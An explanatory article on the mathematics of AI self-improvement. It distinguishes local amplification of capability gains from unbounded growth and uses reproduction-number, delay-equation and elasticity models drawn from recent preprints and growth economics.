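# Local amplification and unbounded growth in AI capability under self-improvement

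## What separates local amplification from unbounded growth?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. They do this by making AI research more productive, for instance by writing code, proposing experiments or finding faster algorithms. In the August 2026 preprint *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists small cases that already exist. In one, an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing time of neural networks.

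A self-improvement loop has local amplification if a small gain in capability grows over the following rounds of development instead of dying away. It has unbounded growth if capability eventually passes every finite level, however slowly. Neither property implies the other, which can be shown with a little calculus.

### Good's argument and the definitions that followed

The argument for an explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

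Ord points out that Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that the designing repeats, with each machine building the next. Even then, the premises show only that each machine is better than the last, and such a series can keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. The numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each step half the size of the one before, never reach 2. Good needed a premise about the size of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That premise is open to dispute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a preprint by nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" because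 ideas may become harder to find and the loop may run into a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power.

Good's conclusion was also weaker than the one that later writers attach to his phrase "intelligence explosion". He concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which would still be true if their intelligence levelled off well above human ability. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the phrase for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

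The term "recursive self-improvement" has drifted just as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several uses:

- Some writers apply it whenever a technology contributes to its own improvement, a test that almost any technology in history would pass.
- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic apply it only to AI that has fully automated the process of its own improvement.
- Others put the weight on acceleration or feedback, whether or not humans remain in the process.

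In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, attribute some of these uses to particular people. They write that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvements, while Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Cunningham records two versions from Clark, a "maximalist" one in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. In the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" also group together fundamentally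 different ambitions.

"Singularity" is also ambiguous. In Cunningham's collection, the economist William Nordhaus uses it for the moment when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, which could happen for a while even if growth is bounded. Tom Davidson and co-authors use "mathematical singularity" for a quantity that approaches infinity at a finite date. The nine economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises as capability rises, with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held fixed.

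### Four claims

Behind the vocabulary there are four claims, in roughly ascending order of ambition.

1. Feedback exists: more capable AI makes AI research go faster than it otherwise would.
2. Small gains amplify: a slight lead in capability grows over the next rounds of development.
3. Capability passes every finite level, given enough time.
4. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

Hardly anyone disputes that feedback exists; Cunningham and colleagues say that AI has long had feedback loops, as most technologies have. But progress also tends to get harder as it goes on, so feedback leads to amplification only if the help from better AI outweighs the added difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), another preprint of August 2026, expresses this balance as a single "reproduction number", by analogy with the spread of a disease.

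The remaining two claims, unbounded growth and a finite-time singularity, concern the whole future of the process. A finite-time singularity means reaching an infinite value at a finite date, which requires passing every finite level first. Unbounded growth doesn't imply a singularity, since a quantity that doubles every year eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use "Type I growth explosion" for growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" for output that becomes infinite in finite time. Both are much stronger than unbounded growth, which doesn't require the growth rate to rise.

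So a singularity implies unbounded growth, and amplification implies feedback. Neither amplification nor unbounded growth implies the other, but showing this requires a model.

### A small gap follows the speed of progress

Let A be capability, some positive measure of what AI systems can do or how efficiently they do it, and let x, or log capability, be its natural logarithm. Equal steps in x are equal proportional gains in A. Doubling A adds about 0.69 to x, whether A goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, and a step of 0.01 in x is a gain of about one per cent in A.

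Suppose a laboratory finds a training trick that leaves it one per cent ahead of where it would have been. The path that capability would have followed without the trick is the reference trajectory. The small gap between the actual path and this one is the perturbation, and local amplification means that the gap widens.

The simplest model lets the speed of progress depend on log capability and on nothing else:

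x' = f(x)

Here x' is the rate at which x changes over time, and f is the rule that gives this rate from the current level of x. An equation like this, relating a quantity's rate of change to the quantity itself, is called a differential equation. If f is smooth, the starting value of x determines its whole later path.

Take the reference trajectory x and a second path slightly above it. The gap between them changes at a rate equal to the difference between their speeds, f(x + gap) − f(x). For a small gap this difference is very nearly the slope of f at x, call it m, multiplied by the gap:

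gap' = m × gap

The speed of the reference trajectory obeys the same law. As x moves, its speed f(x) changes at a rate equal to the slope of f times the rate at which x moves, so

(x')' = m × x'

At every moment, then, the gap and the speed change by the same percentage. Their ratio stays constant, which gives

gap(t) / gap(0) = x'(t) / x'(0)

A small initial gap grows or shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, so it is three times as wide when progress is three times as fast as it was at the start.

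Suppose two cars pass each point on a road at the same speed, but one is two seconds ahead. The distance between them grows when they accelerate and shrinks when they brake, while the lead in time stays at two seconds. A small perturbation in this model is likewise a head start in time, and the gap in capability is that head start multiplied by the current rate of capability growth.

The rule assumes that speed depends only on x. If x' = 1 + t instead, perhaps because investors put in more money every year, progress speeds up steadily, but two paths that start 0.01 apart stay 0.01 apart because the outside money speeds up both equally. Laboratories keep adding staff and chips, so a visible speed-up in AI is poor evidence of amplification, and Burtsev gives the same warning in general terms. His equation for the gap also includes a delay between an improvement and the faster research it leads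 to. With no delay and constant outside inputs, the equation reduces to the rule above.

### All four combinations occur

The speed rule lets us look for models that have local amplification without unbounded growth, or the reverse. Four short equations cover all four combinations of the two properties. They are illustrations and are not fitted to AI data.

| | x stays below a finite level | x passes every finite level |
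|---|---|---|
| **A small gap grows at first** | x' = x(1 − x), starting from 0.01. The gap grows about 25-fold, then vanishes; x levels off at 1. | x' = x, starting from 0.01. The gap and x both grow exponentially. |
| **A small gap shrinks from the start** | x' = 1 − x, starting from 0. The gap decays exponentially; x levels off at 1. | x' = exp(−x), starting from 0. The gap shrinks as 1/(1 + t); x grows as the logarithm of 1 + t. |

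The equations x' = x and x' = 1 − x behave as intuition suggests. Under x' = x, growth speeds up as x rises, so gaps between trajectories widen and x increases without limit. A then grows doubly exponentially but stays finite at every date. Under x' = 1 − x, progress slows as x nears 1, so trajectories that are behind catch up and all converge to 1.

Local amplification is not sufficient for unbounded growth, as the logistic equation x' = x(1 − x) shows. Biologists use it to model a population that multiplies freely until it crowds its habitat. At x = 0.01 the speed is 0.0099. It peaks at 0.25, about 25 times higher, when x reaches one half after about 4.6 units of time. By then, two paths that began at 0.0100 and 0.0101 are about 0.0025 apart. The speed then falls and the gap narrows, returning to its original 0.0001 by the time x reaches 0.99 and continuing to shrink towards zero. An observer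 at the start would have seen real amplification, at a rate only two per cent below that of x' = x, even though the total gain in log capability is less than one.

Local amplification is also not necessary for unbounded growth. Under x' = exp(−x), progress slows as x rises, and a small initial gap in x shrinks to a hundredth of its size after 99 units of time. Yet x grows as the logarithm of 1 + t, which has no upper limit. In terms of capability A, where x = log A, the equation becomes A' = 1, so A rises by the same absolute amount in every unit of time and has no influence on the speed of its own improvement. Human researchers adding a fixed increment each month, with no help from AI, would produce unbounded growth in this mathematical sense. Ord's table of growth laws includes other examples of growth that keeps slowing but never stops, such as A' = 1/A, under which A grows as the square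 root of time.

Local amplification and unbounded growth depend on different features of f. The slope of f at the present level determines whether a gap grows now, while x has a ceiling only if f falls to zero at some higher level. If f stays positive at every higher level, x has no ceiling, because it would still be growing at any level proposed as one. If f does fall to zero somewhere, x cannot rise past that level, however steeply f climbs beforehand. Measuring the slope at today's level therefore doesn't show whether f reaches zero further up.

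If amplification never reversed, so that small gaps never shrank below their original size, the speed would never fall below its original value and x would eventually pass every level. But this condition would have to hold at every level of capability still to come. In the two preprints that derive thresholds for amplification, Burtsev writes that crossing his threshold "does not by itself imply indefinite growth", and Cunningham and colleagues allow that self-sustaining acceleration may hold at one time and lapse later.

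Whether growth is unbounded is also a poor guide to what happens on any timescale that people care about. With time measured in months and a starting point of x = 0.01, the logistic equation x' = x(1 − x/20), which has a ceiling at 20, reaches x = 19 in under eleven months, a gain in capability of more than a hundred-million-fold. The unbounded equation x' = exp(−x) takes about fifteen million years to get there from the same start, so the bounded equation is the greater concern for anyone worried about a sudden transformation.

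### Amplification depends on the scale

So far we have measured the gap in x, which gives the proportional gap in capability. We could equally well measure the absolute gap in A, and doing so can change the conclusion.

Suppose that A' = √A. Starting from 1, capability follows A = (1 + t/2)² and reaches 100 after 18 units of time. A second path that starts at 1.01 reaches about 100.1 in the same time. The absolute gap between the paths grows tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the proportional gap shrinks from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The speed rule gives both results, because the speed of A rises from 1 to 10 while the speed of x, which is A'/A, falls from 1 to 0.1.

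Economists would describe this case with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. Under A' = √A, raising A by one per cent raises the speed of progress by about half a per cent, so the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues add up the effects of all feedback loops, with outside inputs held fixed, into a total elasticity, E. Absolute gaps grow whenever E is above 0, but proportional gaps grow only when E is above 1, because the speed of progress then rises by a larger percentage than capability does. An E above 1 is also their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

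They call growth with E below 1 "fizzling out", which is easy to misread. Under A' = √A, the proportional growth rate falls toward zero, but capability still grows without bound, passing a million after 1,998 units of time.

The choice of scale is unresolved in AI because nobody agrees on the natural unit of capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose scores on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo score is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the strength that sets the odds of winning, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

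Claims about unbounded growth depend less than claims about amplification on whether capability is measured as A or as its logarithm, x. If A passes every finite level, so does x, and vice versa. If one has a singularity, the other has it at the same time. For example, under A' = A², starting from 1, A is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Its logarithm grows far more slowly but also becomes infinite at t = 1. Ord shows that this agreement breaks down for measures with a built-in maximum. The average time between a system's mistakes can go to infinity while its accuracy rises only to 100 per cent, so an infinite value on one measure may mean only a perfect score on another.

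For amplification, where the scale does matter, log capability x is the better choice. A gap in x does not depend on the units of A, so if someone doubles every capability score, a one per cent lead is still a one per cent lead. The log scale also sets a stricter test. On the absolute scale, any positive feedback would count as amplifying, even in A' = √A, where a lead shrinks as a fraction of total capability. In a one-variable model, amplification measured in x coincides with self-sustaining acceleration, so results from the two literatures can be compared directly.

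Practical measures of AI progress tend to be logarithmic. Burtsev defines x as the average logarithm of the factor by which the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen. If every task becomes ten times cheaper, x rises by 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They treat capability as the exponential of that score, which makes the index a log scale where each additional point multiplies capability by the same factor. "Amplification" without qualification therefore means that a small gap in log capability grows.

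## When does a small gain in capability amplify, and when does it die out?

Suppose that AI development runs in cycles, each ending with a new system that helps to build the next one. A laboratory that is slightly ahead of its reference trajectory carries some of that lead into the following cycle, and something outside the loop, such as extra funding, may add a little more:

next gap = R × present gap + new push

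The reproduction number R is the factor by which each cycle multiplies an existing lead. Suppose a single push puts the laboratory one per cent ahead, and nothing is added afterwards. If R is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.8 per cent after one cycle, 0.64 per cent after two and about 0.11 per cent after ten. If R is 1.1, the lead grows to 2.6 per cent after ten cycles.

If the one per cent push recurs in every cycle and R is 0.8, the lead levels off at 5 per cent, because a lead of that size loses one percentage point per cycle and the push restores it. For any R below 1, the lead levels off at the push divided by 1 − R. If R is 1.1, the lead never levels off. It reaches 16 per cent after ten cycles and keeps growing faster.

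Feedback that is too weak to amplify can still have a large effect. At R = 0.8, it turns a steady push into a lasting lead five times the size of the push. Weak feedback can also look like amplification for quite a while. Under the same recurring push, the lead after ten cycles is 9.6 per cent if R is 0.99 and 10.5 per cent if R is 1.01, although only the first lead has a ceiling.

### The parts of the loop

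The cycle equation takes R as given and has no clock in it. Burtsev derives R from the workings of AI research, in a model that runs in continuous time. Its subject is the whole development process, including the human researchers, computers and testing procedures, so the loop doesn't require an AI system that works alone. With the letters for the first two factors changed to avoid clashes, the speed of progress is

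x'(t) = b(t) × h(x(t)) × exp(Φ(x(t − τ)))

The baseline research rate, b, covers the contribution of all outside inputs, such as staff, money and computing power. The factor h is how productive research is at the current capability level, x, without extra help from AI. It normally falls as x rises, since people tend to make the easier discoveries first. Frontier hardening, σ, measures how fast h falls. If σ is 0.6, a one per cent rise in capability makes further research about 0.6 per cent less productive.

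The last factor is the help from AI. Φ is the logarithm of the amount by which this help multiplies research productivity, and its slope is the recursive gain, g. If g is 0.9, a one per cent rise in capability makes research about 0.9 per cent more productive after the feedback delay, τ, which is the time an improvement takes to get through testing, training and deployment and back into research. The help at time t therefore depends on capability at time t − τ.

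Much can go missing on the way. Burtsev therefore splits g into a potential gain, a, which better AI would bring if nothing held up its use, and the operational closure, χ, the share of that potential that reaches the successor system:

g = χ × a

Closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory where people check every AI-written change can have high closure if they check quickly and adopt the good changes. A fully automated workflow has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation, cannot be run safely or is never used in the next system.

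Suppose a is 1.2 and σ is 0.6. With closure at 0.75, g is 0.9, which is above σ, so the help outweighs the added difficulty. If closure drops to 0.4, g falls to 0.48, which is below σ, and the added difficulty outweighs the help even though the AI is as good at research as before.

### Where the threshold lies

Compare the reference trajectory, moving at speed v, with a second path slightly above it. The second path's researchers face harder problems, which lowers their speed by σ × gap as a proportion. They also have better AI, which raises their speed by g times the gap as it stood one delay ago. Multiplying both effects by v gives the linearised equation, accurate as long as the gap is small:

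gap'(t) = −vσ × gap(t) + vg × gap(t − τ)

The first term wears the gap away and the second renews it. Without feedback the gap would shrink at the rate vσ, which gives each unit of lead an average life of 1/(vσ) years. During that life it generates new lead at the rate vg. Over its whole life, then, a unit of lead produces vg/(vσ) units of new lead, and this is the reproduction number:

R = g/σ = χa/σ

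Epidemiologists do the same calculation when they multiply the number of infections a patient causes per day by the number of days the patient is infectious. In the invented example, R is 1.5 when closure is 0.75 and 0.8 when closure is 0.4, and it crosses 1 when closure is 0.5. The formula above is Burtsev's Equation 8. It appears in his conclusion as χ/aσ, which must be a mistake, because R would then fall as the potential gain from AI rose.

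To see how the gap behaves over time, suppose that it grows at a constant rate λ, so that it is proportional to exp(λt). Substituting this into the linearised equation gives the characteristic equation:

λ + vσ = vg × exp(−λτ)

As λ increases, the left side rises, while the right side falls or, with no delay, stays level, so the two sides are equal at exactly one real λ. At λ = 0, the left side is vσ and the right side is vg. If g is larger than σ, the right side is larger at λ = 0, so the two sides meet at a positive λ and the gap grows. If g is smaller than σ, they meet at a negative λ and the gap dies out.

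The characteristic equation also has infinitely many complex solutions, which describe oscillations. None of them can outgrow the real one. For one-variable equations of this kind, Cepeda-Gomez and Michiels (2014), in *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems*, cite a proof that the solution with the largest real part is always the one on the principal branch of the Lambert W function, the function that undoes z = w exp(w). Here that is the real solution:

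λ = W(vgτ × exp(vστ))/τ − vσ

This establishes Burtsev's central proposition that, for positive v and σ and non-negative g and τ, small gaps die out when R is below 1 and amplify when R is above 1. When R is exactly 1, λ = 0 is a solution, so a gap can persist unchanged.

### Why more research effort doesn't move the threshold

The speed v cancels out of R. If a laboratory doubles its staff and budget, and progress goes twice as fast as a result, problems at the frontier get harder twice as fast, but help from better AI also accumulates twice as fast, so R stays the same.

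If there is no delay, and g = 0.9 and σ = 0.6, a gap grows by about 35 per cent each time x rises by one unit (a 2.7-fold gain in capability). More researchers make x rise faster, but they don't change the 35 per cent.

Extra effort does produce a lead. In the version of the example with R at 0.8, suppose one laboratory permanently supplies 1 per cent more effort than it otherwise would. Its eventual lead is 1 per cent divided by σ − g, or about 8.3 per cent. Without AI feedback, the same extra effort would produce a lead of about 1.7 per cent. The feedback therefore makes the lead five times as large, which is the same multiplier as in the cycle equation.

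All this holds in what Burtsev calls the minimal model, where effort enters only through b. Real spending may also change other parts of the loop. He notes that more computing power can raise closure, strengthen the gain from AI or shorten the development cycle. A larger volume of AI-written work can have the opposite effect if it overwhelms the people who review it or the machines that run the experiments. In the invented example, a backlog that cut closure from 0.75 to 0.4 would take the loop from amplifying to damping, even though it was producing more than ever. The claim that effort doesn't change the threshold therefore covers only effort that acts through b, and whether a particular increase in spending acts only through b is an empirical question. Better AI might also pay for the extra effort, but that would be another feedback loop.

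### What a delay does

In many systems a delay is enough to cause instability. If a shower takes ten seconds to respond, someone adjusting it will turn the tap too far, then too far back. Each correction takes effect when it is no longer needed and pushes the temperature the wrong way.

In the linearised equation, the delayed term reinforces the gap whether it arrives early or late, so nothing like this happens. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (Briat, 2017) gives simple proofs of the general result, which covers linear systems whose quantities never turn negative if they start out positive or zero. Such a system is stable with a constant delay if and only if it is stable with no delay. Burtsev relies on this theory for his proposition and offers no separate proof.

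Briat's results also cover delays that vary within bounds and delays spread over a range of times. This is useful because AI improvements don't all help research at once. A better coding assistant may help within days, while a better training method may have to wait for the next large training run. When the gains are spread out like this, only their total has to exceed σ for a small gain to amplify. The restriction to non-negative g is essential, because if better AI somehow made later research less productive by more than σ, a long enough delay could produce growing swings.

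A delay in the feedback does change how fast the gap grows or shrinks. With R at 1.5 and vσ at 1 a year, the gap grows at 0.5 a year if the feedback is immediate and at about 0.29 a year if it takes six months, so its doubling time rises from 1.4 years to 2.4. Below the threshold, with R at 0.8 and the same vσ, a six-month delay slows the shrinking from 0.2 to 0.14 a year.

The next table shows the gap's growth rate per year at R = 1.5. The values of vσ are illustrative and do not come from data. Burtsev uses a half-year delay in his main scenarios as a plausible figure, not an estimate.

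| vσ, per year | No delay | Quarter-year delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| Limit as vσ increases | none | 1.62 | 0.81 |

Raising vσ tenfold raises the growth rate tenfold if there is no delay. With a half-year delay, the same increase raises the growth rate only from 0.29 to 0.68, and no further increase in vσ can take it past ln(R)/τ, which is 0.81 here. When research is very fast, a lead fades almost at once unless feedback renews it, so nearly all of its effect on the next round comes after exactly one delay. The lead then multiplies by R once per delay and can't grow faster than that. Burtsev adds that limits on how far people can divide research into parallel tasks may slow growth before this ceiling does.

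For a laboratory already above the threshold, shortening the delay between an idea and its use in the next system raises the growth rate more when research is faster. In the table, halving this delay from six months to three raises the growth rate by about a quarter when vσ is 1, but by about three quarters when vσ is 10.

These rates describe the gap once it has settled into steady growth, but a one-off gain behaves differently at first. Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that puts it one per cent ahead, with R at 1.5, vσ at 1 and a half-year delay. For six months no feedback arrives, and the lead shrinks to 0.61 per cent. Then better AI starts to help and the lead recovers, reaching one per cent again about 1.7 years after the discovery. Someone who looked only at the first half-year would wrongly conclude that the gain was dying out.

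Epidemiologists also distinguish the size of a feedback from its speed. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two viruses in the Netherlands, notes that the reproduction number gives the number of new cases per infected individual but not how quickly they occur. If the interval between a case and the cases it causes is always the same, the growth rate is the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by that interval, which is again the ceiling ln(R)/τ.

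Going backwards from a growth rate to R is harder. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, observe that for a new disease the reproduction number can only come from the observed growth rate, and that the inference is ambiguous because several different equations connect the two. Burtsev's model has the same difficulty. Rearranging his characteristic equation gives

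R = (1 + λ/(vσ)) × exp(λτ)

If vσ is 1 and a gap grows at 0.29 a year, R is about 1.3 with no delay, 1.5 with a delay of six months and 1.7 with a delay of a year. In this model, R is always above 1 when a gap is growing, but how far above depends on the delay.

When R is close to 1, it is hard to observe even whether the capability gap is growing or shrinking. In Burtsev's approximation for this region, a delay of τ changes the gap's growth rate from vσ(R − 1) to vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ). With R at 1.05, vσ at 1 per year and a half-year delay, the gap would take about 21 years to double.

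### R above 1 and E above 1 are the same condition

The total elasticity E of Cunningham and colleagues, which measures how strongly the speed of progress responds to A, can be read directly from Burtsev's equation if the delay is zero and the baseline rate is constant. Because x is the logarithm of A, the speed of A is A × x'. When A rises by one per cent, the first factor contributes one per cent. The second rises by g per cent through better AI and falls by σ per cent through the harder frontier. Adding these up gives

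E = 1 + g − σ

E is above 1 exactly when g is larger than σ, which is exactly when R is above 1.

The correspondence extends beyond the threshold. In their basic model with AI feedback, Cunningham and colleagues divide E into two parts. The direct effect is how existing algorithmic efficiency affects further discovery without AI help. What they call the core feedback loop is the process in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In Burtsev's terms, the direct effect is 1 − σ and the core loop is g. To apply their condition to data, they divide the core loop by one minus the direct effect and check whether the result exceeds 1. That quotient is g/σ, which equals R.

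The comparison also gives a reason to expect σ to be positive, as the proposition requires. Cunningham and colleagues report that the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so σ is clearly positive there. If σ were zero or negative, meaning that research became no harder as it advanced, R would no longer be meaningful as a ratio. E would still be usable, and any positive g would put it above 1.

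R and E always put a loop on the same side of the threshold, but at different distances from it. With g = 0.9 and σ = 0.6, R is 1.5 and E is 1.3. With g = 3 and σ = 2, R is still 1.5 but E is 2. Converting a published value of one into the other therefore requires knowing σ. Values also aren't comparable when A stands for different things. Cunningham and colleagues apply E to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, while Burtsev's measure is the cost of completing a set of tasks.

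When feedback is immediate, the gap grows at the rate v(E − 1). With a delay, E describes the response only after the feedback has had time to return, so v(E − 1) overstates how fast the gap grows. In the worked example, the formula gives 0.5 a year, but the true rate is 0.29.

### Can the coefficients be treated as constant?

A growth rate calculated from fixed values of v, g and σ is informative only if those values last about as long as the gap takes to grow. Burtsev limits his linearised equation to periods when the coefficients change slowly compared with the gap. Epidemic models often need a similar assumption. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*, for example, assumes that social distancing changes transmission slowly compared with the time between one infection and the next.

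In AI research the trouble is that progress itself changes the coefficients. Burtsev's own example of a frontier, which has a finite limit X, shows how quickly this can happen. He sets

h(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives σ = β/(X − x)

where β determines how steeply research productivity falls as x approaches the limit. As x advances at speed v, the remaining distance X − x shrinks, and σ rises at a proportional rate of v/(X − x), which equals vσ/β. Without a delay the gap grows at vσ(R − 1). Hardening is slow by comparison only if R − 1 is much larger than 1/β. Burtsev uses β = 2 in his main scenarios, so R would have to be far above 1.5.

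The condition fails badly near the threshold. In the case above, R is 1.05 and the gap takes 21 years to double. On this frontier σ would be rising at 0.5 a year, and R would drop below 1 in about five weeks if g stayed constant. Assuming that g is rising too doesn't help. For R to climb through 1 on such a frontier, g has to rise faster than σ, so both coefficients would be changing quickly.

Starting at R = 1.5 is better but not good. With no delay, a constant g and vσ initially at 1, R falls to 1 after about seven months. By then the gap has grown by 21 per cent, and it then starts to shrink. The equation with fixed coefficients predicts growth of 34 per cent over the same period and continued growth afterwards.

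The approximation would still fail if research were slower, because v multiplies both rates. Faster research makes it worse if there is a delay, because the delay limits how fast the gap can grow but not how fast the frontier hardens. At vσ = 10, six months of progress at the initial speed would cover two and a half times the remaining distance to X. The lower rows of the table therefore cannot describe steady growth on this frontier.

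They suit a frontier where σ is the same at every level, so that each proportional gain in capability makes research harder by the same percentage. Even there, v is not constant, because progress keeps speeding up above the threshold. As it does, the growth rate of the gap also rises, moving down the columns of the table towards the ceiling. If g and the baseline rate also stay constant, the speed of progress eventually multiplies by R once per delay. Capability then grows super-exponentially but stays finite at every date, consistent with Ord's result that a fixed delay rules out a singularity.

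The objection does less damage to the threshold than to the growth rates. With no delay, the linearised equation reduces to

gap' = v(g − σ) × gap

and this is exact for a very small gap at every moment, however quickly v, g and σ are changing. If g is larger than σ now, the gap is growing now. To find out how much it grows over a longer period, one has to add up v(g − σ) along the whole path instead of multiplying today's value by the time elapsed.

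With a delay, the sign of g − σ no longer determines whether the gap is growing or shrinking at a given moment, as the example of the shrinking one per cent lead showed, but it still limits how far the gap can move. While R stays below 1, the gap cannot rise above its highest value over the preceding delay. If it climbs back to that value, the feedback comes from a gap no larger than the present one, and since g is below σ, the feedback cannot make up for what hardening takes away. By the same reasoning in reverse, while R stays above 1, the gap cannot fall below its lowest value over the preceding delay. The lead that had shrunk to 0.61 per cent when the first feedback arrived would therefore never fall below that figure as long as R remained above 1, however the speed of research changed.

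## How do several feedback loops combine?

The reproduction number R describes a single loop, but AI development has several. Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones, better AI helps with the search, and AI products bring in money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues combine these loops by multiplying the elasticities along each one, adding the products and comparing the total with 1.

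### Jones's model of research

The rule builds on a model from the economics of growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted "scale effects", meaning that a larger research effort would raise the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this. In his modified model, research still drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on quantities set outside the model, such as the rate of population growth.

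To apply the model to AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. The speed of progress is then

A' = L^p × A^d

The exponent p is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, for instance by running the same experiment in two teams. With p at 0.5, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.

The exponent d measures the direct effect of existing algorithms on further discovery, and equals 1 − σ in the previous section's terms. With d at 0.2, doubling A makes new gains arrive about 15 per cent faster in absolute terms. But the next doubling requires twice the absolute gain of the last, so the proportional growth rate falls by 43 per cent. In this sense, ideas get harder to find even though earlier ideas help.

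With d below 1, growth can stay steady only if the research staff keeps growing. The two effects balance when

growth rate of A = p/(1 − d) × growth rate of L

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, a staff that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains growth in A of about 6 per cent a year. A staff of constant size, however large, cannot sustain any fixed growth rate.

### Adding the loop through AI

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do some of the research. They separate algorithmic efficiency (A) from AI capability (C). Better algorithms raise C, and a higher C speeds up the search for better algorithms.

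Suppose that a one per cent rise in A raises C by c per cent, and that a one per cent rise in C raises the speed of algorithmic progress by k per cent. A one per cent rise in A then raises that speed by k × c per cent through AI, in addition to the direct effect d. Staff and computing power stay fixed throughout. The total elasticity is

E = d + k × c

If d is 0.2, k is 0.5 and c is 1, the total is 0.7, and the growth rate halves by the time A has risen tenfold. Raising k to 0.9 brings the total to 1.1, and the growth rate then rises by about 26 per cent over a tenfold gain in A.

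The elasticities multiply because the second link acts on the output of the first. If AI became much better at research but better algorithms no longer made AI more capable, c would be zero and the loop would contribute nothing. Multiplying also removes some of the arbitrariness in measuring capability. If someone replaced C with its square, c would double and k would halve, so the strength of the loop would not change.

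Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a simple special case in which AI does all AI research. Better algorithms then allow more "AI researchers" to run on the same chips. If their number is proportional to A, Jones's equation becomes A' = A^p × A^d, up to a constant factor. The total elasticity is p + d, which is above 1 exactly when p/(1 − d) is above 1.

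That fraction also appeared in the condition for steady growth, where it was the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research labour. In this simple model, we can therefore predict that the automated loop will amplify if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them grew. This inference requires AI researchers to face the same diminishing returns that human researchers did. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar assumption, that all research inputs interact with existing algorithms in the same way, so that they can use historical data on human researchers. The inference is exact only if progress was steady over the period measured.

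The total includes only effects that feed back into research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Algorithmic progress could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Conversely, an AI system might become much better at drafting contracts without becoming any better at research. That improvement adds nothing to E by itself, but contract drafting earns money, which can fund research.

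### Better AI can pay for its own inputs

In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, better AI raises income, which pays for more computing power and data. The computing power is divided among training AI systems, running trial experiments, and running the AI systems that do research (inference). The strength of the loops depends on six elasticities. The example values below are invented.

| Symbol | A one per cent rise in this ... | ... raises this by the stated percentage | Example |
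|---|---|---|---|
| d | algorithmic efficiency | speed of algorithmic progress, directly | 0.2 |
| k | AI capability | speed of algorithmic progress | 0.5 |
| c | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 1 |
| y | AI capability | income | 0.3 |
| s | training compute and data together | AI capability | 1 |
| q | experimental and inference compute together | speed of algorithmic progress | 0.4 |

Acceleration sustains itself when three channels add up to more than 1:

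kc/(1 − d) + ys + cyq/(1 − d) > 1

The first term is the reproduction number of the core loop between algorithms and AI. The second term covers a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys training chips and data that improve AI further, even without new algorithms. The third term covers a longer loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, the AI earns income, and the income buys chips for research on algorithms.

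The channels that end in new algorithms have 1 − d in the denominator because research gets harder as it advances. Buying chips does not get harder in this model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that one per cent more income adds one per cent more chips and data per year, however much the buyer already has. They also assume that neither the direct effect d nor the second channel exceeds 1, since either would then be enough on its own.

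In the example, the three channels contribute 0.625, 0.3 and 0.15, for a total of 1.075. The core loop would fade on its own, but with the economic loops it is just strong enough not to. The total passes 1 when y, the percentage rise in income for each one per cent rise in capability, reaches 0.25.

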